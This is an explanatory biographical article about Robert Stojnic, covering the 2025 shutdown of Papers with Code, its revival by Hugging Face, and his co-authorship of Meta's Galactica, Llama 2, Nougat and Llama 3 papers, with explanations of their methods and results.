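Papers with Code went down on July 24 or 25, 2025, according to Codesota, and Meta gave no warning. Users saw error messages and garbled text, and nobody answered their questions on GitHub. Within days, the old address redirected to the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets.

The best clue to the reason comes from jeffreysmith, a Hacker News commenter in the thread *Reviving Papers with Code* (nielz_r, 2026), who said he had handled the acquisition for Facebook and then managed the team. He said that Meta abandoned the site's original mission and let it "rot". His account is unverified, but it is consistent with Stojnic and Taylor having worked on language models since at least 2022. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) draws a similar lesson, that even widely used research tools can vanish when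 their owner's priorities change.

Meta partly kept the promises of 2019. The site stayed free for over five years, and its open licence allowed others to save the data lawfully. But Stojnic had also said that joining Facebook would help the site grow for the whole community, and in the end its survival depended on one company's willingness to maintain it.

Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* has the results tables and about 300,000 links between papers and code, in files from the end of July 2025. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* may therefore be too pessimistic in saying that old results tables and links to independent versions of the code are not fully recoverable. Such a snapshot does not restore everything, though. In *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, Arnaud, a user of Hugging Face's forum, asks what happened to his datasets and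 says he could find no word from the Papers with Code team.

### What replaced it

On July 28, 2025, Hugging Face (2025) launched Trending Papers, which shows papers with their code and ranks them by recent GitHub stars. It helped people find popular work, but it did not show which method scored best on a test. Hugging Face had some leaderboards elsewhere. As of January 2026, it required models to be publicly available on its own platform, while Papers with Code had accepted results from anywhere.

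In May 2026, Niels Rogge of Hugging Face launched a fuller replacement, reviving Papers with Code at a new address. The site again has tasks, methods, code links and leaderboards, and includes some papers that are not on arXiv. Rogge uses AI agents to read the papers and build the leaderboards, a job that AxCell could only assist with in 2020. When he presented the site on Hacker News, he was still checking the results himself and had covered only prominent papers.

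In August, *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search* (Rogge, 2026) described a new search engine for the site, which AI agents can also use through a command-line tool. The search engine covers more than 110,000 papers, according to a Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 Papers with Code 논문 11만 편의 하이브리드 검색을 만든 방법* (2026). That figure does not show how many of the papers have results that anyone has checked.

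## What did he work on at Meta AI, and what came after?

Stojnic joined Facebook when it bought Atlas ML in December 2019. His job title there is unclear, as is whether or when he left. Besides AxCell and the tutorials on reproducibility, he co-authored papers on four of Meta's AI projects: Galactica (November 2022), Llama 2 (July 2023), Nougat (August 2023) and Llama 3 (July 2024).

### Galactica, a language model for science

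Galactica addressed much the same problem as Papers with Code: nobody can keep up with the literature. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) noted in *Galactica* that researchers sent an average of 516 papers a day to arXiv in May 2022. Stojnic, the main author of Wikipedia's old search engine, was the last of its nine authors. Search engines can find papers, but people still have to write the reviews, encyclopedia articles and database entries that organise what the papers contain. The team thought a language model could do some of this work, and expected such models to become the next way for people to reach scientific knowledge.

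The Galactica team selected the sources for its training data, while most large language models of the time learned from huge, largely unfiltered collections of web text. Galactica's corpus had 106 billion tokens (words, parts of words or single symbols), 83% of them from 48 million papers. Most of the rest came from code, reference works and scientific databases, and only 1% from filtered web pages. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM each had at least 300 billion tokens to learn from, but half of PaLM's were social media conversations.

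To make up for the small corpus, the team trained on it about four and a quarter times. Earlier research had suggested that repeating data makes models worse, but the largest model kept improving until the start of the fifth pass. The team did not know whether the quality of the text or something about scientific data explained this. The largest model had 120 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, and the team chose that size so it would run on a single server.

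The team also added special markers to the text, which show the model what kind of material it is reading:

- For citations, a pair of markers surrounds the title and first author of the cited paper. A user can later write a sentence, add the opening marker and let the model fill in a paper to cite. Titles gave more accurate predictions than code numbers, but smaller models were more likely to invent a title.
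- For molecules, the markers surround a formula written as a line of characters. Glycine, an amino acid, is C(C(=O)O)N. The model reads these formulas one character at a time, and does the same with proteins.
- For step-by-step working, the markers surround the intermediate steps of a solution, like notes on scrap paper.

In one example of step-by-step working, the question is how much force, beyond the needle's own weight, it takes to lift a 35 mm needle off water. Surface tension pulls on both sides of the needle, so the length counts twice:

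force = surface tension × 2 × length = 0.0728 × 2 × 0.035 ≈ 0.0051 newtons

Galactica wrote out the equation and rearranged it, then wrote a short Python program for the multiplication, which an ordinary computer can do more reliably than the model. The researchers kept program execution turned off in their experiments. They trained the model on 21,543 problems with worked steps, because written solutions usually leave out the steps people do in their heads.

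### How good was it?

Taylor and colleagues gave Galactica the names of 434 well-known equations, asked for the formulas and checked the answers by hand. The largest version got 68.2% right, compared with 49.0% for the latest GPT-3. It scored 20.4% on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, against 8.8% for the 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM. Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on mathematical text, scored 33.6%. These scores are now outdated, as AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

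Galactica reached the 20.4% with an ordinary prompt containing five worked examples, and scored 16.6% with the special markers. On a multiple-choice mathematics test, however, the markers raised its score from 35.8% to 41.3%.

The team also tested the model on proteins, the part of this work closest to Stojnic's earlier field. It removed the proteins of elephants, manatees and their relatives from the training data, then asked the model for keywords describing them. The largest model had an F1 score of 54.5%. On proteins less similar to the training data, it scored 21.9%, no better than a Galactica model a quarter of its size. The team concluded that the model was probably matching each protein to similar ones it had seen. For example, it described one protein from a rock hyrax perfectly, but had trained on a close match from a pygmy hippopotamus. Stojnic's background would have made him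 a natural person to consult on the protein tests, but none of this shows that he designed them.

### The demo

Meta released Galactica with a public web demo, which it took down within days. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had promoted the model as a writing aid. Towards AI quotes him as writing that "this tool is to paper writing as driving assistance is to driving".

Galactica's problem was that it could write something false in the style of a scientific paper. It was a base model, trained to continue text plausibly but without the later training that makes a chatbot more dependable. If asked for an encyclopedia article on a subject that does not exist, a base model may well write one anyway.

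Taylor gave his side a year later, in a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. He said the team had only eight people, far fewer than similar projects, and was overstretched and "lost situational awareness" at launch. The team wanted to find out what scientists would ask, partly to help with later training. It put four warnings about made-up content on the demo and trusted people to treat it as an unfinished model. Journalists asked about things outside science, which he called a "free goal". He accepted that the team should have known better.

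The point about journalists is only partly convincing. The paper advised against using Galactica for general knowledge, but the model was also unreliable within science. It got nearly a third of the equations wrong overall, and almost two thirds of the economics equations. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give truthful answers, it scored 26%, better than its rivals but still low. Taylor and colleagues also acknowledged that its citations were biased towards popular papers, and that real products would need a way to check that a model's output was correct. The team therefore knew about the main weaknesses before the launch, as Taylor himself said.

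Thomas Scialom, another co-author, discussed the withdrawal on the Super Data Science Podcast (*SDS 713*, 2023). His views and Taylor's are not evidence of what Stojnic thought. Taylor referred to a team of eight, but the paper has nine authors, so Taylor may not have been counting Stojnic.

The code library for running Galactica stayed public on the Papers with Code GitHub account after the demo was withdrawn. The account lists the library's last update as March 5, 2023.

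### Llama 2

Eight of Galactica's nine authors, Stojnic included, were also among the 68 authors of Llama 2. This was a general-purpose model, and its chat version had the later training that Galactica lacked. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe the process:

1. The base model learned from 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text, more than four times what Galactica read with all the repeats. Meta left out data from its own products and services.
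2. The team trained it further on examples of good answers to users' requests.
3. Annotators compared pairs of answers and chose the better one. They made over 1.4 million of these comparisons, in 14 weekly batches.
4. Other models, called reward models, learned from the comparisons to predict which answers people would find more helpful or safer.
5. The team trained the chat model to produce answers that the reward models scored highly. It then collected new comparisons and repeated the process, because reward models become less reliable when the answers no longer resemble those they learned from.

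The team also developed a technique called Ghost Attention to keep the model following instructions given at the start of a conversation. Without it, the model's answers matched a detail such as its assigned hobby only 10% of the time by the fourth turn, and never by the sixth. With it, the answers still matched every time at turn 20, although the test covered only hobbies and public figures.

Meta released the base and chat models in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, for research and commercial use. It held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had enough time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to Taylor, the Galactica demo had been released without any checks.

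The largest Llama 2 scored 68.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, close to the 70.0% of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but far below GPT-4's 86.4%. It was weaker at programming, scoring 29.9% on a test where GPT-3.5 scored 48.1%. On MATH it scored 13.5%, less than Galactica. The two models were given different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Galactica's scientific corpus helped.

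Human raters also judged the chat model's answers to about 2,000 prompts meant to provoke unsafe replies. The model did well compared with others, but the authors warned that the rating standards were probably biased in its favour.

### What his place on the paper shows

Llama 2 lists Stojnic among six people under "Technical and Management Leadership" in its note on contributions, which is the clearest evidence of his standing at Meta. He therefore had a senior part in the project, but the label covers both technical and management work, and the note has no description of what any of the six did. Taylor is listed separately, among the core contributors.

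Without that note, the author order would have been a poor guide to Stojnic's role. Most of the names are in alphabetical order, but he is third from last, among the six technical and management leaders listed just before Scialom. Nothing in the list marks those six as a group. Scialom, the last author, shares equal credit with the first, Hugo Touvron, so the convention in biology of listing the senior author last does not seem to apply.

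Touvron and colleagues expected the open release of language models to benefit society on balance if done safely, and they urged developers to run their own safety tests before using the chat model. Their view of open release is consistent with Stojnic's support for open code in 2019, but a paper by 68 employees is weak evidence of what any one of them thinks about AI risk.

### Nougat: from page image to formula

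Nougat was a much smaller project, with four authors, and addressed a problem that Stojnic had already met with AxCell. AxCell could read a paper only from its LaTeX source, which is often unavailable and does not exist for old scanned papers. Text copied from a PDF is a poor substitute because it loses the structure of formulas. For instance, the 2 in x² may come out as an ordinary digit after the x.

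Blecher, Cucurull and colleagues (2023), in *Nougat*, got around this by working from a picture of the page:

1. The program crops the margins and fits the page into an image of 896 by 672 pixels.
2. A neural network called an encoder divides the image into small patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. These also reflect what is nearby, so the network can take account of a symbol's position.
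3. A second network, the decoder, writes out the text one token at a time, using both the image and what it has written so far. It produces headings and paragraphs in a simple markup language, and formulas and tables in LaTeX.

The program had to learn from pages paired with the correct text, and the team knew of no such collection. They made one mainly from arXiv papers, for which they had both the PDF and the LaTeX source. The source does not show where the pages will break, so they trained a simple classifier to guess each paragraph's page from its words, then looked for the exact break by comparing the source with the text in the PDF. They kept only close matches, about 47% of pages. With some material from two other collections, the dataset came to 8.2 million pages. The team also blurred and distorted the images so that the program could handle scans.

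Blecher and colleagues measured errors by dividing edit distance, the idea behind Stojnic's Wikipedia spell-checker, by the length of the text. A score of 0.07 means roughly seven wrong, missing or extra characters per hundred.

| | All text | Plain text | Formulas | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nougat | 0.071 | 0.058 | 0.128 | 0.211 |
| GROBID, an existing program | 0.312 | 0.363 | 0.727 | 0.626 |

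The formula scores probably make Nougat look worse than it was, because LaTeX often has several ways to write the same formula and the test counted any difference as an error. GROBID's formula score is not a fair measure of the alternatives either. GROBID missed many formulas, and because it was not built to produce LaTeX, the team passed the ones it found to another program.

Nougat's worst fault was repeating the same sentence or paragraph over and over, usually after a mistake. This happened on 1.5% of test pages. It happened more often with unfamiliar kinds of document, and immediately with languages that do not use the Latin alphabet. The team replaced random tokens in the training text to teach the program to carry on after an error, which cut failed pages by 32% for unfamiliar documents.

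The team also found a way to detect the loops. At each step the decoder gives every possible next token a score. The highest score varies irregularly in normal text but settles into a steady pattern in a loop. The program measures this variation over 15 tokens at a time, and stops if the measure hardly changes over the last 200 tokens.

Nougat was slow too, taking about three seconds a page on one graphics card, while GROBID could process more than ten whole PDFs a second. Nougat also read each page separately, so it sometimes skipped or invented section numbers.

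Stojnic is the last of the four authors. He may have supervised the work, but the order of the names is not reliable evidence of that, as Llama 2 shows. Lukas Blecher, the first author, had already written the program for turning pictures of formulas into LaTeX that the team paired with GROBID.

### Llama 3 and after

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists Stojnic as a core contributor, a label for people who worked on the project for at least two thirds of its duration. The label doesn't show which part he worked on. Taylor says on his website, rjt1990, that he himself led the work on reasoning. The paper came out in July 2024, so Stojnic was probably still at Meta early that year.

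Ross Taylor, Stojnic's old co-founder, has since started another company, General Reasoning. Entrepreneur First lists its founders as Ross Taylor and Chengxi Taylor, and its founding year as 2025. AI Engineer's *General Reasoning* adds a third co-founder, Kip Parker, and neither source mentions Stojnic.

The company builds tools for training and testing AI agents, including a platform that had more than 330 practice environments when it opened to the public in 2026. One of its benchmarks, KellyBench, has agents bet on a simulated season of Premier League football. Every leading model tested lost money on average, according to AI Engineer.

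It is unclear what Stojnic has done since Llama 3. A profile of him on SourcePulse, a website about GitHub projects, describes him only as "Creator of Papers with Code".
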